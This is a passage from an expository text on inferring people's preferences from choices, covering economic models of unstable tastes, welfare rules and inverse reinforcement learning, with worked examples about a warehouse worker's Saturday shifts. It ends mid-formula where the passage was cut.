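The theory is easier to test if the analyst can observe the experience. Suppose Ruth turned down the $180 shift before she had worked any Saturdays and accepted it after working five. If experience changed her answer, other workers should change theirs in the same way after five Saturdays. If two workers with the same experience and the same offers keep giving different answers, the analyst needs another explanation.

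Habit models make utility depend on past consumption. Suppose Ruth's utility is log(this year's spending − half of last year's spending). While she spends $20,000 a year, her utility is log(10,000). If she starts spending $30,000 a year, her utility rises to log(20,000) in the first year but falls to log(15,000) in the next, once she is used to it. A fixed function can therefore describe someone whose wants grow with their income, as Easterlin claimed people's do. This function also implies that Ruth will find overtime harder to refuse after a year of living on overtime pay.

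*Consumer Demand Under Price Uncertainty*, by Coppejans, Gilleskie and colleagues, shows that a person who foresees that smoking will become a habit will smoke less when future cigarette prices are more uncertain. The paper tests this on American teenagers and finds less smoking in cities where prices fluctuated more. A model in which people consider only today's price would not predict this pattern, but other differences between the cities may explain it.

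### Tastes a person has yet to discover

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in *Preference Discovery*, assume that people have fixed tastes but don't know what they are. In their model, a shopper finds a random selection of goods available on each trip and spends her budget on what she expects to enjoy most. She then corrects her estimate based on how much she enjoyed it.

Suppose the shopper knows that x helpings of a vegetable give her a utility of α × x<sup>γ</sup>, but doesn't know α or γ. Two meals are enough for her to learn her taste exactly. If one helping gives her 3, α must be 3. If four helpings give her 6, then 4<sup>γ</sup> = 2, so γ is 1/2.

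But she never buys anything she expects to dislike, so she never finds out whether she was wrong. One of the three economists had assumed she would dislike celeriac until she tried some and liked it. If Ruth is convinced she would hate working on Saturdays, she may refuse every Saturday shift for years and miss one she would have enjoyed. Her refusals would be consistent, so a test such as GARP can't show whether people know their own tastes.

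The model predicts that choices will be less stable among people who are young, poor or forgetful, and for goods that people seldom buy, such as houses. It also predicts that experienced people will rarely choose to try something new, but that when they do, any surprise is more likely to be pleasant. Evidence that experienced shoppers change their minds as often as beginners, or that people pushed into trying new things are mostly disappointed, would count against the model.

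Some evidence suggests that experience reduces violations of expected utility only when people see the results of their choices. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment by Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker in which people repeatedly made choices like those in Allais's experiments. Violations became less common when people saw how their gambles turned out, but not when they repeated the choices without seeing the outcomes.

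In the basic model, the shopper treats her guesses as certain. A shopper who knew she might be wrong would have a reason to work one Saturday as an experiment.

### More than one ranking

A person might also have several rankings and use different ones on different occasions. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, ask how many rankings it takes to explain someone's choices. They assume that the person always chooses the same option from the same menu, so the ranking can change only when the menu does.

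In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking fits his choices, because it would put chicken and steak in the same order on both menus. Two rankings do, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner may think that a restaurant serving frog's legs has a cook good enough to trust with a steak.

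Kalai and colleagues proved that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choices among N options. Let b be an option that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. For each of the other N − 1 options, write a ranking with that option first and b second. If the person chooses an option other than b, the ranking that puts it first explains the choice. If they choose b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking that puts a missing option first explains the choice because b is second.

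Two rankings can explain any pattern of choices a diner makes among three dishes. There are three menus of two dishes and one of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns, and a single ranking can explain only six of them. The frog's legs story is convincing because it gives a reason for switching that an analyst could check by asking the diner about the cook.

With N options, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero as N grows. So if two or three rankings explain someone's choices among 50 options, those choices are unusually orderly. But the number of rankings isn't always a good measure of how orderly choices are. A polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows a simple rule, yet explaining the guest's choices among eight slices takes three rankings.

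Ruth might choose what is best for her colleagues unless that would leave her short of rent, in which case she chooses what is best for herself. Modeling her choices takes two rankings of the options, and the analyst can use her rent to predict when she will switch between them. Without a rule for switching, the analyst could explain her choices only after she had made them.

### The smallest change in taste

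Instead of counting rankings, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, measure how far a person's tastes must have moved. They add a changing term to a fixed utility function:

utility on occasion t = v(everything bought) + α<sub>t</sub> × (amount of one good).

Only α<sub>t</sub> varies, so the person's taste for that one good can rise or fall while v stays the same. A fall in taste affects choices like a tax on the good. If a bag of rice becomes worth $1 less to Ruth, she will shop as if its price had risen by $1.

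This is enough to explain her two contradictory trips to the shop. Suppose only her taste for rice changed, and measure the change from her taste on the first trip. On the second trip, rice cost $1 a bag and beans $2, and she bought one bag of rice and four of beans. If she shopped as if rice cost $p, this bundle would have cost her p + 8, and her earlier bundle of four rice and one beans would have cost 4p + 2. The contradiction disappears if the earlier bundle would have cost more than the one she bought, which requires p to be more than 2. Her taste for rice must therefore have fallen by more than $1 a bag.

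Changes in taste can nearly always explain a person's purchases. Adams and colleagues proved that if a person buys a different amount of one good on every occasion, changes in taste for that good alone can explain everything they buy. The model can fail only when the person buys the same amount of that good more than once, because the ordinary test then applies to the other goods bought on those occasions. It is therefore unsurprising when a change in taste fits the data, but the size of the smallest change that fits can still be informative.

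They applied the method to British spending surveys from 1980 to 2000, when tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods. They followed people aged 25 to 35 in 1980 and compared those who had left school by 15 with those who had stayed longer. Within each group, they looked at light, moderate and heavy smokers.

The price rise alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any group. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes had shifted further away from tobacco in the more educated than in the less educated. Among heavy smokers, the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers also accounted for how much people drank, the effect of education was significant only for moderate smokers who drank little. Heavy smokers who drank heavily had hardly changed their tastes.

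Each round of the survey covered different households, so the researchers had to assume that people kept their place in the order from lightest to heaviest smoker. They also counted anything that made people want less tobacco at a given price as a change in taste, even if people had only learned that smoking was dangerous.

An analyst could measure Ruth's taste for free Saturdays in the same way. If she refused $230 one week and accepted $180 the next, the value she placed on a free Saturday must have fallen by at least $50. If she refused $180 one week and accepted it the next, the smallest possible change is zero, because she may have been indifferent both times.

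### A tally of passing thoughts

None of these models describes how a person makes up their mind. In a 2010 forum post, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kaj Sotala complains that utility theory ignores hesitation and the time people spend deciding. He summarises an alternative, decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993.

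In this theory, a person's attention moves between possible results, and each thought adds to a running tally. The person chooses an option once it is far enough ahead. Ruth's utilities, from the earlier example, are 10 for a sunny free Saturday, 6 for the shift and 0 for a rainy free Saturday. When she thinks of sun, staying at home gains 4, and when she thinks of rain, the shift gains 6. Suppose the chance of sun is 70% and she thinks of sun 70% of the time. Expected utility theory implies that she will always stay at home.

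Ruth will take the shift 30% of the time if she acts on her first thought, about 26% of the time if she waits until one option is 10 points ahead, and less than 10% of the time if she waits for a lead of 30. The theory implies that people make better choices when they take longer over them. The tally can also start closer to a familiar option, so that people in a hurry tend to do what they usually do.

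An experimenter could test these predictions by giving some people ten seconds to choose and others ten minutes. If the time made no difference, that would count against the theory but not against the logit rule, which makes no predictions about time.

Sotala notes that decision field theory still assumes fixed payoffs. Ruth's attention may wander, but a sunny Saturday is always worth 10 to her once she has it. Sotala thinks real people's values change more than that. A commenter replied that a model is useful only if it predicts better than its rivals. The commenter argued that simple economics correctly predicts that people buy less of something when its price rises, whereas the evidence for decision field theory seemed to come from artificial laboratory tasks. Sotala agreed that utility functions can be a useful simplification in some situations.

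### Fewer choices ruled out

In all these models, the more an analyst lets utility vary, the fewer choices the model rules out, and the less we learn when it fits. Decision field theory is a clear example. Busemeyer and Townsend built it in stages, each of which added a quantity and included the previous stage as a special case, so the final version can never fit a set of choices worse than ordinary expected utility does. A good fit therefore supports the added quantities only if they also improve predictions of new choices.

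As Jacobs points out, economists can test the assumptions of stable preferences and rational choice only together. If Ruth's choices contradict each other, the analyst must assume either that her tastes changed, as Adams and colleagues did with smokers, or that she made a mistake, as in the logit rule. The two assumptions can lead to opposite advice, since an adviser should correct a mistake but respect a change in taste.

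### Ranking options when choices conflict

Ruth has both accepted and refused overtime, so the union official can't tell whether it makes her better off simply by looking at what she chose. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that relies only on choices. It says that x is better than y for a person if they never choose y when x is available. If Ruth would always accept $300, however tired she was and however the supervisor put the question, the $300 shift is better for her than the free Saturday. If she sometimes accepts $180 and sometimes refuses, the rule doesn't rank the $180 shift against the free Saturday.

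The rule can't rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. If someone offered Ruth all three, she could never choose B, because A was available, or C, because B was, or A, because C was. Since she has to choose one, at least one of the three rankings must be false.

The rule can still settle some questions when irrelevant numbers sway people, as in the cordless keyboard experiment. Suppose Ruth would pay up to $16 for the keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. Buying it for $10 makes her better off and buying it for $70 makes her worse off, whichever number she saw. At $30, the rule can't determine whether buying it makes her better or worse off.

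Bernheim and Rangel proved that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. But a single mistaken choice can remove a ranking. Under the logit rule, people choose each option on the menu some of the time, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule would never rank anything. They therefore allow analysts to leave out some choices, such as those made in confusion, as long as the analysts give a reason. An official who leaves out the choices Ruth made when tired will be able to rank more options, but has to defend the view that tired people don't know what is good for them.

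### A true preference beneath the errors

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and judge a person's welfare by what they would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes each person has an inner rational agent whose choices are distorted by their psychology. If no such agent exists, removing a person's errors may not leave a consistent set of preferences.

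Suppose Ruth takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the canteen counter. She knows how both taste and how they affect her health, and she hasn't miscalculated anything. If her reasoning contains no error, correcting errors won't reveal whether she really prefers cake or fruit. The objection is weaker when someone has plainly made a mistake. A person who values a guaranteed $22.50 at $20 because they misread the instructions would probably welcome the correction.

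*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the approach by distinguishing reasoning well from having consistent preferences. Economists could ask which consistent preferences Ruth should have, given the ones she has now, without claiming that a rational agent inside her already has them. But Ruth's preferences would be consistent if she always chose cake or if she always chose fruit, so an adviser couldn't decide which to recommend on consistency alone.

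### Choosing for a changing self

Advice is harder still when a decision will change what the person wants. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as a group whose members may want different things. Each outcome gets a weighted average of the utilities those selves assign to it, and the weights need not be equal.

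Suppose Ruth can move permanently to weekend work. She now rates staying in her current job 6 and moving 2, but she knows that if she moved, she would come to like weekend work and rate it 9. If she stayed, she would still rate her current job 6. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self weight w and her future self weight 1 − w, moving scores 2w + 9(1 − w) and staying scores 6. She should move if w is less than 3/7, or about 43%.

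Bernheim and Rangel's rule would probably give no answer here. When a person has a different but consistent utility function in each set of circumstances, and the same options are available in all of them, the rule ranks one option above another only if the person's selves in all those circumstances agree. Pettigrew's method can settle disagreements between selves, but someone must choose the weights and put the selves' utilities on a common scale. Comparing those utilities is as hard as comparing one person's toothache with another's, because choices can't show how large one self's utilities should be relative to another's.

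## Computational inference: recovering a reward function from behaviour

A program that answers shift offers for Ruth while she is away could copy her past answers, but it would have nothing to copy if the warehouse introduced a new kind of shift. If the program had a model of what she wants, it could still choose an answer. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of methods for inferring wants from behaviour. It represents them as a reward function, which gives a number to each situation and action and is the machine-learning counterpart of a utility function.

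Economists infer wants for the same reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had changed so little that past sales couldn't show how people would respond to a lower one. So Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners wanted, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

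### States, actions and policies

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In their version of the problem, an observer knows what a person does and how the world responds, and looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour optimal.

Suppose Ruth starts each week in one of three states: rested, tired or ill. When she is rested or tired, she chooses between two actions, working on Saturday and staying at home. Working when rested leaves her tired the next week, and working when tired leaves her ill. Staying at home always leaves her rested. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. Ruth's policy is to work when rested and stay at home when tired, so she works every other Saturday.

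Because her actions affect later weeks, the observer also needs to know how much she cares about the future. IRL methods usually assume discounting, meaning a reward counts for less the later it comes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each week counts half as much as the week before.

One reward function that explains Ruth's policy gives 3 for a Saturday at work, 0 for a Saturday at home and −6 for a week of illness. If she starts rested, her policy is worth 3 + 0/2 + 3/4 + 0/8 + 3/16 + … = 4. If she is tired, staying at home is worth 0 + 4/2 = 2, because she is rested the next week. Working when tired would give her 3 but make her ill. Being ill is worth −6 + 4/2 = −4, so working when tired is worth 3 − 4/2 = 1, which is less than staying at home.

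### Rewards that fit equally well

Many other reward functions explain the same policy. If every reward is zero, all policies earn the same, so Ruth's is as good as any other. This reward function explains any behaviour, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, dismisses it as silly. To avoid such solutions, Ng and Russell looked for a reward function under which the person's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

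Other alternatives are harder to dismiss. Ruth may not mind being ill, but get nothing out of working when she is tired:

| Ruth's state | What she does | Next week | Reward if she dislikes being ill | Reward if she dislikes working tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | works | tired | 3 | 3 |
| Rested | stays at home | rested | 0 | 0 |
| Tired | works | ill | 3 | 0 |
| Tired | stays at home | rested | 0 | 0 |
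| Ill | stays at home | rested | −6 | 0 |

If Ruth dislikes working tired, working while tired is worth 0 plus half the value of being ill. Being ill is now worth 0 + 4/2 = 2, so working is worth 1, as before, and staying at home is still worth 2. The last column includes the loss from the illness on the Saturday that causes it, and a loss of 6 next week counts as a loss of 3 now.

An analyst can make any number of such changes. Pick a number h for each state, and let β be the discount factor, which is 1/2 for Ruth. Then set

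new reward = old reward + β × h(next state) − h(current state).

This adds an amount one week and subtracts it the next, so it gives no policy an advantage over another. In the table, h is −6 for being ill and 0 for the other states.

Suppose the warehouse buys lifting machines, so that working when tired leaves Ruth tired instead of ill. She will start working every Saturday if she dislikes being ill, but will carry on as before if she dislikes working tired. The two reward functions explained her past behaviour equally well, but they predict different behaviour once the machines arrive. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car could fail in the same way if it learned its rewards in a city and then drove in the country.

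An observer could settle the matter by seeing what Ruth does once the machines arrive. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that an observer can work out someone's rewards, up to a constant, from their behaviour in two environments that respond differently enough to the person's actions.

### The maximum-entropy method

Real people make exceptions to their policies. Suppose Ruth works on 89% of Saturdays when she is rested and 25% when she is tired. Between 2008 and 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed a method for inferring rewards from such records. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL.

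Entropy measures how unpredictable choices are. The method looks for the most unpredictable policy that still matches certain totals in the records, so that it doesn't read in patterns the records don't support. It works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses some features, which are things the person might care about. For Ruth, they could be working on a Saturday and being ill.
2. The program adds up each feature over the records, discounting later weeks. Starting from a rested week, Ruth's totals are about 1.33 Saturdays worked and 0.07 weeks of illness.
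3. The program gives each feature a weight, which is the reward for one unit of it. The weights can start at zero.
4. The program calculates the long-run value of each action under these weights, and from that the probability that Ruth takes it.
5. The program calculates the totals that these probabilities would produce. With weights of zero, they are 0.91 Saturdays worked and 0.08 weeks of illness.
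6. The program raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the records than in its predictions, lowers the weight of any that is less common, and returns to step 4 until the totals match.

Ruth works more than the program first predicts, so the weight on working rises. The program then predicts too much illness, so the weight on illness falls. The weights settle at 3 for working and −6 for illness.

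Step 4 uses three formulas. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, Q(s, a) the long-run value of that action, and V(s) the value of being in the state. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × V(next state),

V(s) = log(sum of e<sup>Q(s, a)</sup> over all the actions available), and

probability of a = e<sup>Q(s, a)</sup> / (sum of e<sup>Q(s, a)</sup> over all the actions available).

The last formula is the logit choice rule applied to long-run values. It rules out a reward of zero, because Ruth would then work on about 48% of Saturdays when rested and 42% when tired.

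In an early application, Ziebart and colleagues studied the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. According to Rawat and Rust, the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes that were not in its training data.

### The same formulas in economics

Economists already had these formulas. In 1987 John Rust extended the logit choice rule to decisions with long-run consequences. His model, which economists call a dynamic discrete choice model, is a random utility model applied to long-run values. It adds a random amount to each action's long-run value to stand for reasons the analyst can't see, such as a football match, and Ruth takes the action with the highest total. If the random amounts have the distribution behind the logit rule, the last formula gives the probability of each action.

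Ruth knows that next week she will again be able to take whichever action has the highest total. The logarithm in the second formula, the one for V(s), is the average of that highest total.

The maximum-entropy program also arrives at the same weights as the method economists usually use, maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Rawat and Rust show that the likelihood peaks when the recorded and predicted feature totals are equal, which is also where the maximum-entropy program stops.

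The two fields explain the randomness differently. In Rust's model, Ruth always takes her best action, and her choices look random only to someone who can't see her reasons. In maximum-entropy IRL, she behaves as if she valued being unpredictable, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people would. Both accounts give the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the records which is right.

### What makes the answer unique

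We can't tell from Ruth's exact probabilities whether she dislikes being ill or dislikes working tired. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that two reward functions produce the same probabilities if and only if the formula with h turns one into the other. The maximum-entropy program inferred that Ruth dislikes being ill only because the analyst gave it a feature for illness and none for working tired.

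Economists often assume instead that they know the reward for one action in each state. Suppose an economist assumes that staying at home is worth 0 to Ruth whether she is rested, tired or ill. The only reward function that then fits her records is the one in which she dislikes working tired. The economist and the analyst with the two features both fit her records perfectly, but they disagree about what she will do when the lifting machines arrive.

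The economists' assumption, which Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous", is easier to defend in some cases than in others. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang studied people who read stories in paid episodes, and assumed that someone who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it. That is more plausible than assuming that Ruth is indifferent to illness.

Machine-learning researchers have tried other restrictions. Justin Fu and colleagues proved in 2018 that their method can recover rewards, up to a constant, if the rewards depend only on the state and the effect of every action is certain. They then tested the method on a simulated four-legged ant with two legs disabled. The ant learned a new way to crawl using the recovered reward, whereas an ant trained by an imitation method failed completely. The proof doesn't cover Ruth, because her reward depends on whether she works.

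Both fields also tend to assume that people know how the world responds to their actions. When they don't, a mistaken belief can look like a different preference, as with Ruth's refusal of the Saturday shift. In a study of professional tennis players, Axel Anderson and colleagues instead assumed that a server wants to win the game, and inferred what servers believed about where to aim.

Some questions have the same answer under every reward function that fits. As long as working tired makes Ruth ill, her policy is worth 4 from a rested start under either column of the table, compared with about 3.4 for working whenever she isn't ill and 0 for never working. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the differences in value between policies do not depend on which fitting reward function an analyst uses. So a friend could advise Ruth to keep working every other Saturday without knowing what she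 dislikes, but would need to know that once the machines arrived.

### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues at Google describe a much larger application in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). In their model, a state is a stretch of road and an action is a turn. They trained it on 110 million trips, and the largest version has 360 million parameters, most of which are rewards for individual stretches of road.

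Rawat and Rust report that the resulting routes were 16–24% better, meaning that the model's top-ranked route matched the traveller's exactly more often. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43% under hand-tuned rules to about 50%, a relative gain of 16%. The 24% gain was for mopeds and scooters, which the team could test only in some places.

Much of the improvement came from the separate rewards for each link. In nine test cities, the hand-tuned rules matched 43% of drivers' routes, a model that weighted only general road features matched 46%, and the full model matched 50%. But a reward for a single link may reflect a mistake in the map as well as drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. The model corrected for this by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward, although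 drivers presumably did not value the gate itself.

The team acknowledges that some of the learned rewards are not people's true preferences. The drivers were also using Google's navigation during these trips, so some may have been following its suggestions. Both problems make the rewards less reliable as evidence of what drivers want, though they matter little if the aim is to suggest routes that people will take.

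### Money as an optional feature

The road features that the Google team names include travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and type of road, but not money, so a driver with no use for money is no harder to model than one who cares about it a great deal.

An analyst can include money in the reward function without assuming that people want it. If Ruth doesn't care about pay, its estimated weight will be close to zero. If payment for a favour offends her, a feature for being paid by a friend can get a negative weight. IRL doesn't rely on nonsatiation either, so the fact that many people don't seek money is a weak objection to it.

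Leaving money out is a mistake when people care about it. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge because of a $5 toll. A model with no feature for tolls can still fit their routes by giving the bridge a low reward, but it will still predict that drivers avoid the bridge after the toll ends. More generally, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) note in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a reward that reproduces people's current journeys may poorly predict how they would respond to a toll or a road closure.

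### Not knowing how a person plans

All these methods assume something about how people act on what they want. The Google team got slightly better results by assuming that drivers compare every route over the next ten steps and only estimate what lies beyond. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn without assuming anything about the planner, their term for the procedure that turns a reward function into actions.

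They prove that the observer could learn nothing about the reward. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is short, because one such planner ignores the reward and simply does whatever the person does. Let R be the reward function that gives Ruth 3 for working and −6 for being ill. All of these explanations fit her policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ruth |
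|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best action | R | She wants to work and avoid illness, and chooses well. |
| Perverse: takes the worst action | −R | She wants to be ill and hates working, but always defeats her own aims. |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing, and just does what she does. |

More data can't separate these explanations. When the lifting machines arrive, the perverse planner with −R will make the same choices as the rational one with R, and an indifferent planner can have any behaviour built into it. Yet a program designed to help Ruth would act to make her ill if it relied on the perverse explanation. The program also can't find a course of action that would do reasonably well whatever Ruth wants, because for any course there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

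The recipe with 1s and 0s from the online arguments also fits, if the planner looks only at the present moment.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate it. Any planner and reward that fit Ruth must together produce her behaviour, so they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The indifferent explanation adds only a reward of zero to her behaviour, which takes hardly any extra code, so it is close to the simplest possible. The perverse explanation is about as simple as the rational one, because it differs only by two added minus signs.

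These results hold for programming languages in which such small changes take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation was the shortest only if they already knew that explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than the indifferent one, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, when irrelevant numbers change what people will pay, the account would have to give the size of the effect for each person and product. Even if the conjecture is false, we still can't tell R from −R by choosing the simpler account.

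Their example of a poker game shows how the problem could arise with an ordinary person. Alice has a full house, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it. He probably doesn't have that pair, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her two possible reward functions are exact opposites, and she acts sensibly under both. An observer who assumed that people want money would miss the second possibility.

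### What could rule out the wrong explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann think an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, but they do not conclude that the task is hopeless. The weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance is enough to rule out the perverse and indifferent explanations. The maximum-entropy method already assumes more than this. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman go further and build in particular human failings, such as false beliefs.

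Less extreme cases are harder. Ruth works on a quarter of the Saturdays when she is tired. Working on those days may be a mistake, or she may have needed the money in those weeks, and both explanations are reasonable. The theorem matters more here than for ruling out a Ruth who secretly longs to be ill, because here the answer depends on which assumption we choose.

Asking Ruth what she wants helps only if we assume that people usually know what they want and say so, because her answer is also behaviour, and a perverse planner could make her say the opposite of what she wants. That assumption is safe when the question is whether she likes being ill, but less safe when it is which of her choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. In another study, some people changed their minds about the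 rational answer to Allais's problem after hearing an argument for the other side.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. One explanation is that they have a rough model of how wants lead to choices and use it to infer wants from choices, which psychologists call inverse decision-making. Suppose a colleague thinks it equally likely that Ruth loves free Saturdays or doesn't care about them. She will refuse a Saturday shift at ordinary pay 88% of the time if she loves them and 50% of the time if she doesn't care. One refusal raises the chance that she loves them from 50% to 64%, because 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50) ≈ 0.64. Refusing a shift at much better pay is stronger evidence. If she would refuse that shift 50% of the time when she loves free Saturdays and 12% of the time when she doesn't care, one refusal raises the chance from 50% to 81%.

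Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people infer others' preferences by working backwards from their choices. Participants ranked 47 choices that other people had made by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Their rankings agreed with the predictions of a model that inferred preferences in this way. Children seem to do something similar. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, found that a simple choice model from economics matched the inferences that young children drew about what others liked.

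People can also use what they know of someone's tastes to learn about the world. In the brain-imaging study *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, participants watched other people play slot machines that paid out in food. Some of these players had different tastes from the participants, so copying them would have worked poorly. Participants instead worked out which foods each machine was likely to give.

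These studies support Armstrong and Mindermann's view that people share assumptions about how others choose, which a program could use. But people may agree with each other and still be wrong, and they don't always agree. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An experimenter could test observers' accuracy by making someone want certain tokens, as Vernon Smith did in his markets by paying for them, and asking the observers to work out which ones. When nobody has induced the want, the experimenter has no known answer to check the observers against.

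## Computational inference: people who are biased, learning or changing

A program can't infer what Ruth wants without assuming something about how she turns wants into actions. Most programs assume that she usually takes the better option and makes only random mistakes. But she may have a bias that pushes her the same way every time, or she may still be finding out what she likes. Her wants may also change, perhaps because of the program.

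### Building biases into the model

Suppose Ruth sets out from home for a salad bar, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Another branch of the shop was closer to her home, in the other direction. She would have gone to that branch if she had wanted a doughnut all along, and she would have kept walking if she had wanted a salad.

Impatience can explain both choices. Suppose a doughnut gives her a utility of 6 when she eats it and −8 an hour later, when she feels sick, while a salad gives her 2.5. She divides the utility of anything d hours away by 1 + d, which is called hyperbolic discounting. The closer branch is half an hour from home, the other is an hour away, and the salad bar is an hour and a half away.

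| Where Ruth is | Salad | Doughnut, closer branch | Doughnut, branch on her route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| At the door of the shop on her route | 1.7 | – | 2.0 |

In 2016 Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman published a method that can make this kind of inference. It calculates how likely different combinations of preferences, beliefs and degrees of impatience are to produce the observed behaviour. These combinations can include one in which Ruth went in because she wrongly believed the salad bar was closed. Participants who were shown similar behaviour also explained it by such failings, and took them into account when judging what the person liked.

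The method can find only biases that its designers thought of. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried instead to learn the biases from behaviour in many similar tasks. They concluded that this is difficult without some prior knowledge, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that an observer can sometimes infer more about the preferences of an irrational person than of a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows the type of irrationality. If Ruth were patient, she would have gone straight to the salad bar, and an observer would have learned only that she preferred salad. An observer who knows she is impatient can also infer that doughnuts tempt her.

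Later work has added to the list of biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in what people pay attention to, in driving and other settings, and finds that standard IRL sometimes fails to capture how people with limited attention behave. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with impatience, a habit of repeating earlier choices, short-sighted planning and lapses. Its subjects are language models, so it doesn't show that the same list would be enough to describe people's choices.

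### How much a wrong model matters

No list of biases will be complete, so it matters how much a slightly wrong model of Ruth can distort a program's inferences about her. Researchers call this kind of model error misspecification.

Assuming the wrong amount of noise does little harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) analysed which departures from the standard models lead to faulty inferences. They found that a wrong noise level makes all the inferred rewards too large or too small by the same factor, so Ruth's ranking of policies stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to people who are slightly mistaken about the aim of a task. In a new setting, the inferred reward does about as well as the person's own mistaken aim would, apart from the usual error from limited data.

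A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, for all the common models, even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a reward function that ranks policies very differently from the person's own.

Suppose Ruth counts next week half as much as this week, but the program assumes a factor of 0.49. In the earlier example, working when tired was worth 1 to her and staying at home was worth 2. The program could subtract 490 from the reward for working when tired and add 1,000 to the reward for the week of illness that follows. At a factor of 0.49, these changes cancel out (0.49 × 1,000 = 490), so the altered rewards fit her behaviour as well as the original ones. But at Ruth's real factor of 0.5, the illness adds 500, so working when tired seems to be worth 1 − 490 +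 500 = 11, more than staying at home. A program that used these rewards to try to help her would get her to work when tired, which would make her ill.

Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for small errors about how the world responds to a person's actions. As a remedy, they suggest restricting the reward functions the program may consider. Few people would believe that Ruth gains 1,000 from a week of illness, so a sensible restriction would rule this example out. But it is hard to find restrictions that don't also rule out what the person really wants.

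Errors in the records can also mislead the program. If Ruth works on 50.1% of Saturdays but the program estimates 49.9%, it will infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate count this as the worst possible error because they measure how differently two reward functions rank policies, regardless of the size of the rewards. But if Ruth is almost indifferent, the error does her very little harm. It would harm her a lot only if she had strong preferences and very often failed to act on them.

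Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They did prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but their proof uses a contrived person who departs from the model only at the exact actions the observer happened to record. They then ruled out such cases with an assumption called log-concavity. Roughly, it means that once raising the reward for chocolate has made someone choose vanilla less, raising it further never makes them choose vanilla more. Under this assumption,

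expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model's predictions of the person's actions,

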